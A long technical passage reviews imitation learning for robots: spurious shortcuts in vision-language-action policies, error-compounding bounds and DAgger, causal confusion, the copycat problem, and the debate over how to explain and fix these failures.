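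Background details can also correlate with the task within one project. In the Berkeley AutoLab UR5 recordings, people moving around in the background caused visual changes that coincided with changes of task. In Language Table, another sub-dataset, the lighting changed from time to time, but independently of the task, so a policy couldn't use it to predict what the robot should do.

Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly task and viewpoint are correlated in a simple case. Two datasets of equal size share no tasks or viewpoints, and within each dataset the task u and the viewpoint v vary independently. Entropy, H, measures variety in bits. It is 0 for a constant, 1 for two equally likely values and 3 for eight.

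The viewpoint reveals which dataset a recording comes from, which is worth 1 bit, and nothing more about the task. The mutual information I(u, v) is therefore 1. In the pooled data, the entropy of the task is its average entropy in the two datasets plus 1 bit for the choice of dataset, and the same holds for the viewpoint. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the normalised mutual information is

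2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

The warehouse has one task and one viewpoint per week, so C = 0 and the result is 1, which means each factor determines the other. With two equally likely tasks and two equally likely viewpoints in each dataset, C = 4 and the result is 0.5. With eight of each, C = 12 and the result is 0.25.

The viewpoint provides 1 bit of information about the task in all three cases, but that bit is a different share of the information needed to identify the task in each. In the last case, a policy that uses only the viewpoint has to guess among eight tasks, and its wrong guesses raise the training loss.

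The formula can also mislead. If each dataset has one task but eight viewpoints, C = 6 and the result falls to 0.4, even though every viewpoint still identifies the task with certainty. More viewpoints may help in practice for other reasons, such as a cue being harder to learn when it is spread across many viewpoints.

Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound for datasets that share some tasks or viewpoints. It reaches zero when the datasets share all of them, which is too optimistic because task and viewpoint can still be correlated if their frequencies differ between datasets. For example, the warehouse could have used both bins and both camera positions in both weeks. In week one, 90% of the recordings used the left bin and, independently, 90% used the door camera. In week two, both figures were 10%. In the pooled data, 82% of recordings would still pair the left bin with the door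 camera or the right bin with the other camera, and the normalised mutual information would be 0.32.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a real robot must pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book is stacked on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with one background colour. The researchers tested a diffusion policy against the white background that usually went with horizontal pulls. A data-selection method called Cupid traced failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulling against white, and once the dataset was rebalanced, the policy succeeded 84% of the time. Another method, which learned to tell failed states from successful ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead.

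### The spoon and the coke can

Xing and colleagues found a striking failure in three policies trained on OXE. In a simulator called SIMPLER, they gave each policy the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", a task from the Bridge sub-dataset. All three policies consistently went to pick up a coke can, a task found only in the RT-1 sub-dataset. Nobody had planted a cue here. The scene's resemblance to RT-1 recordings is a likely cause, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified the specific correlations that such policies use. (Whether reaching for the can shows that the policy has a wrong goal is a separate question.)

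They then created the correlation themselves in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation. In all ten tasks the robot must put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl's starting position and the matching instruction differ. One dataset paired some starting positions with one range of camera viewpoints, and a second paired other positions with another range. The crossed tests swapped the viewpoint ranges. Because the researchers had removed the benchmark's second bowl, a policy that relied on the viewpoint would reach to a place where there was no bowl.

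They trained a diffusion policy and a small VLA, MiniVLA, from scratch, and fine-tuned π0, a VLA already pretrained on large robot datasets. All three could fail every crossed test. The policies improved when each dataset covered a wider range of viewpoints or when the two datasets' ranges were closer together. As the data improved, the policies first stopped doing the wrong task and only later completed the right one. More bowl positions per dataset also helped the two VLAs but didn't reduce the diffusion policy's shortcut, probably because it receives no instruction.

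The researchers chose viewpoint settings around the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so the experiments show that diversity and separation matter, but not how often real datasets fall on the wrong side of that point.

Extra variety in demonstrations helps only if it is independent of the task. In one experiment, raising the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, with a different viewpoint for each task, reduced MiniVLA's success in crossed tests to zero. If two viewpoints cover five tasks each, the policy needs other information to choose between the five, and the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task is about 0.46. With one viewpoint per task, it rises to 1 because the viewpoint alone identifies the task.

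### Following the camera on a real arm

For the physical test, Xing and colleagues placed a tissue bag and a snack bag in front of an AgileX PIPER arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of moving the tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving the snack bag, all from the right camera. Both bags were on the table in every demonstration. After fine-tuning on these recordings, π0 often moved whichever bag had been paired with the current camera in the demonstrations, regardless of the instruction.

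The researchers tried two remedies. They added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints to bridge the two datasets. Separately, they used an image-generation model to re-create each recording from the other camera's viewpoint. People scored the videos for shortcuts, giving 1 if the policy clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 for an ambiguous attempt, and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction, even if it failed.

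| Training data | Shortcut score | Success in crossed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Each of the two swapped pairings had ten trials, so the success rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. This is reasonable evidence that bridging helped, but not enough to rank it above synthetic viewpoints.

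The bridge didn't remove every misleading rule. If the third object makes up half of the recordings from each camera, the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4, but the left camera is still never paired with the snack bag. A policy could fit all the data by handling the third object when told to and otherwise choosing a bag by viewpoint. The zero shortcut score suggests that π0 learned something more general, though another policy might not. π0 may have done so because it already needed the instruction to recognise the third object.

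Swapping objects in the images also reduced shortcut use. Xing and colleagues cut objects out of recordings, filled in the background and pasted other objects in their place. On a real arm that had learned to associate a banana or a watermelon with a particular camera and tablecloth, the shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25. In SIMPLER, it fell only from 1.0 to 0.68. They did not report success rates for either experiment.

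Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, fine-tuned π0 to fold cloth using different mixtures of real and synthetic video, and found that adding more synthetic video did not steadily improve robustness. In that experiment they measured robustness by error in predicting recorded actions, which can be a poor guide to success. But they also tested policies on a physical two-armed robot, and report that choosing the mixture carefully improved success in unfamiliar conditions by over 54%.

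### When the scene overrides the instruction

A policy can learn a shortcut without a planted camera cue if the objects in a scene already reveal the task. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested the official LIBERO versions of three VLAs, first with the instruction removed. They then kept the familiar scene layouts and gave 50 new instructions that were feasible there but had little or no support in the fine-tuning data. For each new instruction, they recorded whether the robot completed the requested task or the one it had been trained to do in that scene.

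| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: requested task | New instruction: practised task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Succeeding without an instruction isn't necessarily a fault, because the practised task is a sensible guess when no other task has been requested. Success without an instruction was about 10% or lower in the one group of LIBERO tasks where the scene stays the same and only the goal changes. The last column of the table is more worrying, because it shows robots that were given an instruction and did something else.

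Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so the low success on requested tasks partly reflects a lack of skill. To isolate the effect of the practised task, Fang and colleagues removed its object from one group of scenes and repeated the instructions. Average success on the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%. The object had evidently led the robots to depart from their instructions, though they still failed most of the time without it.

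Their remedy changes how the policy produces actions, without retraining it. One branch computes an action a from the image and instruction, and another computes an action a₀ from the image alone. The robot executes a₀ + ω(a − a₀), where setting ω above 1 amplifies the instruction's effect. With a separately trained image-only branch, π0.5 completed the requested task 21.7% of the time, up from 13.2%, and the practised task 36.2% of the time, down from 60.9%. It still did the practised task more often than the requested one.

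### The same data can produce different shortcuts

Xing and colleagues attribute shortcut learning mainly to the data, but the choice of model also matters. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, filmed from widely separated viewpoints. In crossed tests, π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA reached for the wrong bowl position in 99 to 100% of trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. Its success rate was only 10%, but its failures had a different cause.

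Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model generally increased its use of shortcuts, even when the replacement scored higher on general benchmarks. The researchers also blocked individual inputs at different layers and found that visual information shifted the planned action towards the misleading cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrected this shift in later layers, but in models prone to shortcuts the correction was weak or even reversed.

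Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains a small extra network to identify the task from the policy's visual features, while training the visual part of the policy to make that network fail. The visual cue keeps changing during training, so the instruction becomes a more reliable signal of the task. On the LIBERO tasks, π0's success in crossed tests rose from 0% to 48% and its shortcuts disappeared, with almost no loss on familiar pairings. For π0.5, the method worked in two of three training runs, and average success on familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

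Gerigk and colleagues repeated the test on a physical ALOHA robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. A SmolVLA variant took the shortcut in 17.5% of crossed trials when only the cup's colour predicted the side, and in all of them when a blue towel in the background also predicted it. After task scrubbing, it succeeded in every crossed trial with both cues. The effect is large, but it comes from one trained model and 40 trials per condition. The researchers also tuned the scrubbing strength partly on crossed-test success, which an engineer couldn't do without knowing the cue.

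### Training a policy to disregard the viewpoint

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train two networks. One learns to give similar summaries of a clip when its viewpoint, background or lighting changes, and the other learns to summarise those changes. The policy then learns to predict the first network's summary of the next few frames. It chooses actions using that prediction and a description of the present that is trained to be separate from the second network's output.

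They tested this on a LIBERO setup like Xing's, with five tasks filmed from the left and five from the right. The ordinary VLA never succeeded in crossed tests and had a shortcut score of 0.73. The full method reached 58% success and a score of 0.05. Versions with some parts removed help to explain why:

| Version | Success on familiar pairings | Success in crossed tests | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|---|
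| Ordinary VLA | 68% | 0% | 0.73 |
| With altered recordings added | 82% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Predicting ordinary visual features | 76% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Full method without prediction | 50% | 62% | 0.03 |
| Full method | 66% | 58% | 0.05 |

Training the policy on summaries that leave out the viewpoint reduced the shortcut. Prediction was not responsible for the reduction, since the version without it had the lowest shortcut score. Prediction mainly improved performance on familiar pairings.

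Adding altered recordings barely helped in Kim and colleagues' experiments, which seems to conflict with Xing and colleagues' success with synthetic viewpoints on a real arm. The results probably differ because the two groups altered different recordings. Xing and colleagues generated the missing combinations for the two tasks in question. Kim and colleagues altered a separate, larger collection, so the recordings of the ten LIBERO tasks still paired each task with one side.

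In an experiment on a physical UR5e arm, the training demonstrations paired red targets with the left view and blue targets with the right. When the pairing was swapped, the ordinary vision-language-action model (VLA) followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and took the shortcut in 47.2%. The full method followed the instruction in 80.2% of trials and never took the shortcut. A version that used a summary of the present instead of the future did about as well.

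A policy that no longer depends on viewpoint can still be bad at following instructions. On the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, the same method averaged 69.1% success under visual changes, 11.4 points better than the best competing model. When the instructions were changed, it succeeded 2.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% for that competitor.

### From planted cues to robots at work

The tests that identify shortcuts most clearly use cues chosen by the researchers, often ones that predict the task perfectly. A cluttered table is closer to what a deployed robot will encounter, but the cause of a failure there is harder to identify. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on simulated tasks and then added three to five unrelated objects to the table. On a coffee-making task, π0.5's success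 rate fell from 90% to 58%.

Sun and colleagues attribute such drops to shortcuts, partly because the image regions that π0.5's attention layers weighted most rarely matched the regions people had marked as relevant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap across eight tasks was 0.170 without clutter and 0.159 with it. But the overlap was already low in the familiar scenes, where the policy usually succeeded, and attention can be misleading. When Gerigk and colleagues forced π0 to give most of its attention to the instruction, it still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials. π0.5 may instead have failed because the added objects looked unfamiliar. However, when Sun and colleagues trained the policy's attention to match the relevant regions, success on the cluttered coffee task rose to 85%, so irrelevant parts of the image probably contributed to the failures.

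None of these studies measures how often shortcuts cause failures in working robots. Their real-robot tests involve a few tabletop tasks, and Xing and colleagues call for longer deployments to look for unanticipated shortcuts. They also point out that the developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics largely avoided OXE and collected more controlled data, which may reduce the problem, but later fine-tuning can bring it back. The π0.5 model that usually did the practised task in Fang's tests had this careful pretraining before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO. A warehouse that fine-tunes a good general policy on two weeks of its own recordings takes the same risk, and a crossed test will reveal a shortcut based on camera position only if the testers move the camera.

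## Why do imitation errors compound, and is causal confusion a separate fault?

Moving the camera exposes a viewpoint shortcut, but it wouldn't explain the errors of the hypothetical warehouse arm that gripped a parcel by one corner. Its demonstrations were sound, but the bad grasp put it in a situation no operator had recorded, and its next errors took it further from what the demonstrations covered.

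This is covariate shift caused by the policy's own errors, which change the situations it encounters but not the right action in each one.

### The cost of one departure

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on the cost of imitation errors grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem for a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let J(π) be the expected total cost when the policy controls the robot, and J(π*) the expected total when the expert does. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert reaches. A test on held-out demonstrations estimates exactly this error rate. Then

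J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

To derive the bound, imagine that the policy and the expert start the same task and meet the same random events. Until the policy first departs from the expert's choice, both are in the same situation. Let ε_t be the probability of a disagreement in the expert's situations at step t, so that the average of ε_t over all steps is ε. The first departure can happen at step t only if the policy disagrees with the expert in a situation the expert reached, so its probability is at most ε_t. The error rate on the expert's situations places no limit on what the policy does after that. In the worst case, it pays the full cost of 1 at this step and every later one, T − t + 1 in total, where the expert would have paid nothing. Adding up the possibilities gives

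J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ_t ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ_t ε_t = T × Tε = T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10. This worst case occurs when all the errors fall on the first step. The policy then errs on that step in 10% of episodes, which still averages 0.001 per step. Those episodes are wrong for all 100 steps, and the rest are perfect. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps and the policy never recovers, the expected cost is about 4.9. Many manipulation tasks probably lean towards the worst case, because they begin with a grasp and everything afterwards depends on it.

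### Training on the policy's own situations

Now let ε be the probability of a disagreement averaged over the situations that the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof uses a series of hybrid runs. In hybrid t, the policy controls the robot for the first t steps and the expert controls it for the rest, so hybrid 0 is all expert and hybrid T is all policy. Hybrids t − 1 and t are the same until step t, so both reach that step in the same situations, which the policy produced. The expert then acts in hybrid t − 1 and the policy acts in hybrid t, after which the expert finishes both. Their costs can differ only if the two actions differ, and then by at most u. The expected cost therefore rises by at most uε_t from one hybrid to the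 next, where ε_t is now the probability of a disagreement in the policy's own situations. Over T steps, these increases add up to at most uTε.

For the same T = 100 and ε = 0.001, with u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1 instead of 10. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound of 0.1 to 0.2 and the bound of 10 to 40.

The comparison is slightly too favourable because it assumes the same ε in both cases. A policy that errs 0.1% of the time in the expert's situations may err far more often in its own, and behaviour cloning neither measures nor lowers that second rate. The bound also depends on u. If the cost counts the steps at which the policy disagrees with the expert, u can't exceed 1. If an expert could recover from any slip within five steps, u would be about 5 and the bound 0.5. But if the arm drops a parcel where no operator could retrieve it, every remaining step may incur a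 cost of 1. Then u approaches T, and uTε is no better than T²ε.

To reduce a policy's errors in the situations it reaches itself, engineers need to know what the expert would do there, but those situations change as the policy is trained. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), therefore alternates between training the policy and collecting new data. Engineers first train a policy on recordings of the expert performing the task. The policy then controls the robot while a computer records the situations it reaches, and the expert labels each one with the action they would have taken. Engineers add these examples to the dataset, train a new policy on all the data, and repeat. They keep the policy that performs best in validation. In early rounds, the expert may control some of the steps, because a poor first policy would otherwise fill the dataset with situations that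 no later policy reaches.

After roughly uT rounds, at least one of the policies has a cost at most uTε_N above the expert's, plus a constant. ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so the bound is weak if no available policy can match the expert across them. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex in its weights. In practice, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at driving in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

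Labelling is awkward on a physical robot because the expert has to give the right command at every instant without controlling the robot. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes this as cognitively challenging. An operator who takes over when the robot is about to fail, as in Physical Intelligence's Recap method, supplies similar corrections more naturally.

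Ross and colleagues measure ε in the expert's situations for the T² bound and in the learner's situations for the uT bound. Spencer and colleagues print the T² theorem with ε measured in the learner's situations. The inequality still holds in that form, because u can't exceed T, but it no longer describes what a low error on demonstrations guarantees.

### Small errors in continuous commands

These proofs treat each action as either right or wrong. That suits a game controller with a few buttons, but a robot's joint speed can take any value, so a learned policy will almost never match the expert's exactly. If every inexact command counts as an error, ε is close to 1 and T²ε exceeds the highest possible cost. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can approximate a simple function more and more closely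 as it sees more examples, while its rate of exact matches stays at zero. A useful theory has to measure how far a command is from the expert's, and under that measure errors can grow exponentially.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct families of control problems in which n demonstrations are enough to bring the total error over the expert's H steps down to about ε_n. Yet for any learning method that returns a "simple" policy, some problem in the family produces an execution error of at least

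C × min{1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²)}

C is a constant that doesn't depend on H. L limits how steeply the policy's output can change, and M limits how sharply it can bend. The second term caps the growth. Lengthening the task from 100 to 200 steps multiplies 1.05^H by about 131 but only quadruples T².

Surprisingly, these systems are stable. The effect of a push fades exponentially, both when the system receives no commands and when the expert controls it. The learned policy's reactions cause the instability.

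A simplified, invented example shows how. Let x be an arm's sideways displacement from the demonstrated path, in millimetres. Without any command, x halves at every step. On arm A, a command u changes x to 0.5x + u. Arm B's motor is wired in reverse, so the same command changes x to 0.5x − u. Arm A's expert corrects with u = −0.55x and arm B's expert with u = 0.55x, and either correction shrinks the displacement to −0.05x. But if arm A's policy has learned the correction for arm B, the displacement becomes 0.5x + 0.55x = 1.05x at each step, and an error of 1 mm grows to 131 mm after 100 steps.

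The learner can't tell which arm it has from demonstrations that never leave the path, because x and u are always zero. In this toy version, the learner could stay safe by never correcting. Simchowitz and colleagues' construction rules that out, because a policy that gives no commands would not match the expert on the demonstrations.

The example also shows why it can help to execute a chunk of commands without checking the sensors in between. Suppose arm A's policy plans four commands at once, still using the rule for arm B. Only the first is large, because the policy plans the others as if the first will nearly remove the displacement. The arm is stable on its own, so the displacement then shrinks, and after four steps it is about an eighth of its original size instead of 22% larger. However, the arm can't react to anything that happens during the chunk.

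In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of their hard system, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and executing commands in chunks of four or eight improved it further. Sending random commands or none at all produced larger errors at first but eventually smaller ones than every learned policy, which indicates how difficult the system is for imitation learning.

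The exponential result assumes that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics and can't practise on the system or ask the expert for more demonstrations. It also assumes that the policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has no random noise that varies with the state. Diffusion policies and chunking don't meet these conditions on the policy. Many VLAs use similar techniques, which engineers often justify as a way to represent several strategies for one task, but they may also help when every demonstrator uses the same strategy.

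Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning can also avoid severe compounding of errors if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. But if a system may be unstable without control, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error. All these lower bounds concern worst cases, so they don't predict the error of a particular robot.

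### More information, worse imitation

None of the bounds depends on why a policy errs. The warehouse arm kept swinging left because it repeated its last movement instead of turning towards the right bin. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general fault as mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a policy can fit them well by braking when the light is on. But the light is an effect of braking, and a policy that brakes only when the light is on won't stop for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were covered, the policy would have to respond to the pedestrian, so removing information would improve the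 driving.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a car that must rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version of each task, the policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the number, or the screen was left unmarked. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations, and both reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the dataset grew, the original policies approached the expert's score, while the confounded ones needed many more demonstrations to catch up or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded policy played worse even though its held-out error was lower.

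The researchers had planted those cues, so they also reproduced Wang and colleagues' results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the two policies received the car's recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

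The ranges for interventions and collisions are wide and overlap. Still, adding history nearly halved the distance while improving the predictions, and de Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion. The figures fit that explanation but don't show which part of the history the policy wrongly relied on.

In causal inference notation, p(a | s) describes the expert's actions in situations as they arose, and p(a | do(s)) describes the expert's actions in situations someone has set by hand. For example, switching on the dashboard light by hand wouldn't make the driver brake. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy has to model p(a | do(s)) to be robust, which means relying only on the true causes of the expert's actions.

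Their remedy is to search for those causes by experiment. They divide the observation into n variables and train one network to act on any subset of them. At each training step, a random mask hides some of the variables, and the network also receives the mask as input. The trained network therefore contains 2ⁿ policies, each based on a different assumption about what causes the expert's actions.

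The researchers then look for the best mask in one of two ways. They either ask the expert what to do in the situations where the differently masked policies disagree most, or run the policies and compare their total rewards. Pong has 30 variables and therefore more than a billion possible masks, so they fit a linear model that estimates how much each variable helps or hurts.

When rewards guided the search, the policies for MountainCar and Hopper performed nearly as well as the original policies after tens of episodes, and the search found the correct causes. On Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol for the previous action. Expert queries also worked on MountainCar and Hopper, and DAgger needed far more of them (tens of thousands on Hopper) to reach similar rewards. But queries did not work on the Atari games. The method also depends on separating the variables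 cleanly. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's variables together, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

Using reward to guide the search makes the remedy depend partly on the reward being correct, a dependence that imitation otherwise avoids. De Haan and colleagues also say they validated their solution only in settings simpler than the realistic ones that motivated it.

### Repeating the previous action

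All of de Haan's planted cues revealed the previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) study this form of causal confusion by itself and call it the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs. Two successive video frames may be enough to recover the last action, since they show how the robot just moved.

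Suppose that in a 200-frame recording, a driver waits at a red light for 100 frames and then drives for 100. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only in the frame where the driver sets off, an error rate of 0.5%. When this policy controls the car, it repeats its own last action, so it keeps braking and is wrong in all 100 frames in which it should be driving.

A copycat policy takes its cue from its own previous actions, so each wrong action becomes the next misleading input. The shortcut and the compounding error are therefore parts of the same loop. This doesn't happen with a cue such as camera viewpoint, which stays the same whatever the robot does. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the copycat problem both as causal confusion and as an instance of shortcut learning.

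Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated control tasks, using policies that received the last two observations. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. In every task, the imitators' actions were more predictable than the expert's. The network's mean squared error was about 38 times lower for the imitator than for the expert on a humanoid, and about three times lower on HalfCheetah, a running robot. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. This correlation is suggestive, but it covers only six tasks. A robot that is stuck for some other reason will also behave predictably, and some of the HalfCheetah policies never started to move.

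Removing past observations would also discard useful information, such as how fast other cars are moving. Wen and colleagues instead train a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to make that network fail. The adversary also receives the current action. Without that input, the policy's features would have to exclude all information about the previous action, including what it shares with the current action, which the policy needs to predict.

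Chuang and colleagues change the training target instead. One part of their network receives the history and learns to predict the change in action, a_t − a_{t−1}. During steady driving the change is zero, so the last action helps little in predicting it, and this part has to learn features that capture whatever precedes a change. A second part combines these features with the latest image to choose the action. They report that the method outperforms earlier ones in the driving simulator CARLA and on three robot-control tasks.

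### The dispute over hidden causes

Spencer and colleagues accept that policies come to rely on their own past actions, but reject de Haan and colleagues' causal explanation. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous situation and action as a confounder, a common cause that makes an irrelevant variable appear to influence the expert. Spencer and colleagues answer that the learner in those experiments observes every variable. By the standard definition, a situation s and an action a are unconfounded if p(a | do(s)) = p(a | s), and Spencer and colleagues find no true confounder that would make these two probabilities differ.

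They argue that behaviour cloning would recover the expert's rule given unlimited, sufficiently varied data and a network able to represent that rule. Real policies fail because the data are finite or the network is too limited. The policy then relies on a feature that predicts actions well but feeds the policy's own mistakes back to it, which causes covariate shift.

A hypothetical dataset of 10,000 driving frames shows when the causal account adds something. The driver meets a pedestrian 50 times, for ten frames each time, and brakes in exactly those frames. In each frame, the brake light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier.

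| Pedestrian | Brake light | Driver's action | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Off | Brake | 50 |
| Yes | On | Brake | 450 |
| No | On | Drive | 50 |
| No | Off | Drive | 9,450 |

A policy that follows the light is wrong in 100 frames, or 1%, while one that follows the pedestrian is never wrong. If the camera shows the pedestrian, the recordings favour the right rule, and a policy that follows the light either was trained on too few such frames or failed to learn from them. Spencer and colleagues have this case in mind.

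Now suppose the driver could see the pedestrians but the camera couldn't. When the light is on, the driver brakes in 450 of 500 frames, so following the light is the best rule available, and a million more frames wouldn't change that. Once the policy controls the car, however, the light shows the policy's own last action, so the car never starts braking. Spencer and colleagues grant that a hidden common cause leads to poor imitation even with unlimited data.

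They say the hidden case would also appear as covariate shift, but that depends on what counts as the situation. In the recordings, braking was right in 90% of the frames with the light on. If the car now brakes at random, a pedestrian is present in only about 5% of the frames that follow. The policy receives the same input as before, but the right action has changed. This is covariate shift in the strict sense only if the situation includes the pedestrian, whom the policy can't observe. But when the policy observes everything, causal confusion and feedback-driven covariate shift seem to be two descriptions of one failure.

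The experiments don't fully settle which description fits de Haan's results. Some confounded policies caught up when they had more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would predict. They also report getting reasonable results when they repeated such experiments with stronger optimization and different networks. Their table shows behaviour cloning scoring close to the expert on common benchmarks, including −107.8 against the expert's −99.6 on MountainCar and 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper. But de Haan's original policies also approached the expert on those tasks, so the table doesn't show what happens when the policy receives the previous action.

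Their concession probably covers many working robots. An operator standing beside an arm can see things that a wrist camera misses, and Wen and colleagues deliberately used incomplete observations in their copycat experiments. DAgger would help only partly in such cases. The car would learn from the new labels that a lit brake light doesn't call for braking, but it still couldn't see a pedestrian outside the camera's view.

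### Three regimes, and what each account recommends

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the policy can represent the expert's rule and whether the demonstrations cover the situations the policy will reach. They measure coverage by C, the largest ratio, across situations, of how often the policy visits a situation to how often the expert does.

| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert? | Coverage | Remedy |
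|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Enough data to learn the expert's rule | Behaviour cloning with more data and a flexible policy |
| Goldilocks | No | The expert visits every situation at least occasionally (C is finite) | Saved demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | The expert never visits some situations (C is infinite) | Repeated access to the expert, as in DAgger |

In the Goldilocks regime, the performance gap between behaviour cloning and the expert is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With the earlier numbers and C = 5, the bound is 0.5, between DAgger's 0.1 and the general bound of 10.

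Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE to close the remaining gap without asking the expert again. In one version, engineers run the policy in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then give the matching demonstrations more weight. If tilted parcels make up 1% of the demonstration frames but 5% of the policy's frames, those demonstrations count five times as much. The retrained policy reaches different situations, so the engineers re-estimate the weights and train again. The extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the weights, and perfect weights bring this bound back to 0.1. Reweighting cannot help with situations that never appear in the demonstrations.

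The case for ALICE rests on these proofs because behaviour cloning already did so well on the benchmarks that the researchers had little room to show an improvement. They call for harder benchmarks. They also acknowledge that they are speculating when they place many practical problems in the Goldilocks regime.

On Spencer's account, the remedy for a car that follows its brake light is more data and a more flexible network, then reweighting in a simulator, and further expert labels if the demonstrations have gaps. On De Haan's, it is to run experiments to find which inputs cause the expert's actions, then train a policy that ignores the rest. Wen and Chuang would keep the history but suppress what it reveals about the last action. If pedestrians are outside the camera's view, none of these methods supplies the missing information, and the engineers need another sensor.

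### One past, several destinations

Driving researchers have since built a more direct test for copying. In an ordinary recorded drive, a car mostly continues its recent motion over the next few seconds, so a planner can score well by extrapolating that motion. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, cite a finding that a simple network using the car's own state can outperform much more elaborate planners.

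Zhou and colleagues keep the first second of traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. They then search the map for other places the car could reach by changing lanes, turning or driving straight on, and choose goals as far away as the original one. This creates several tasks with the same past but different correct actions, so a planner that merely extrapolates will head for the same place in all of them. They run the test in a simulator where the car's actions determine what happens next, and record collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and whether the car reaches its goal.

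As with the crossed tests for viewpoint shortcuts, a failure here is ambiguous. If most recorded cars drove straight through a junction, a planner may turn left badly because its training data included few left turns, rather than because it is copying its past motion. A car that drives straight on when its goal is to the left is better evidence of copying than one that turns left and clips the kerb.

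Zhou and colleagues also combine an imitation-trained planner with reinforcement learning, which rewards progress and arrival and penalises collisions and leaving the road. They report clear improvements in safety and adaptability over imitation alone. The planner practises in situations its own actions produce, which should help under either explanation of the fault. Adding reinforcement learning also brings back a hand-written reward, which a policy can game.

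The conditions for copying can arise in VLAs too, because robot commands usually change smoothly and some models, such as π0.7, receive recent observations. Chunking may not prevent the problem, because a new chunk can continue the movement of the last one. To check, engineers could give a robot the same recent movements with two different instructions and see whether its next movement changes.

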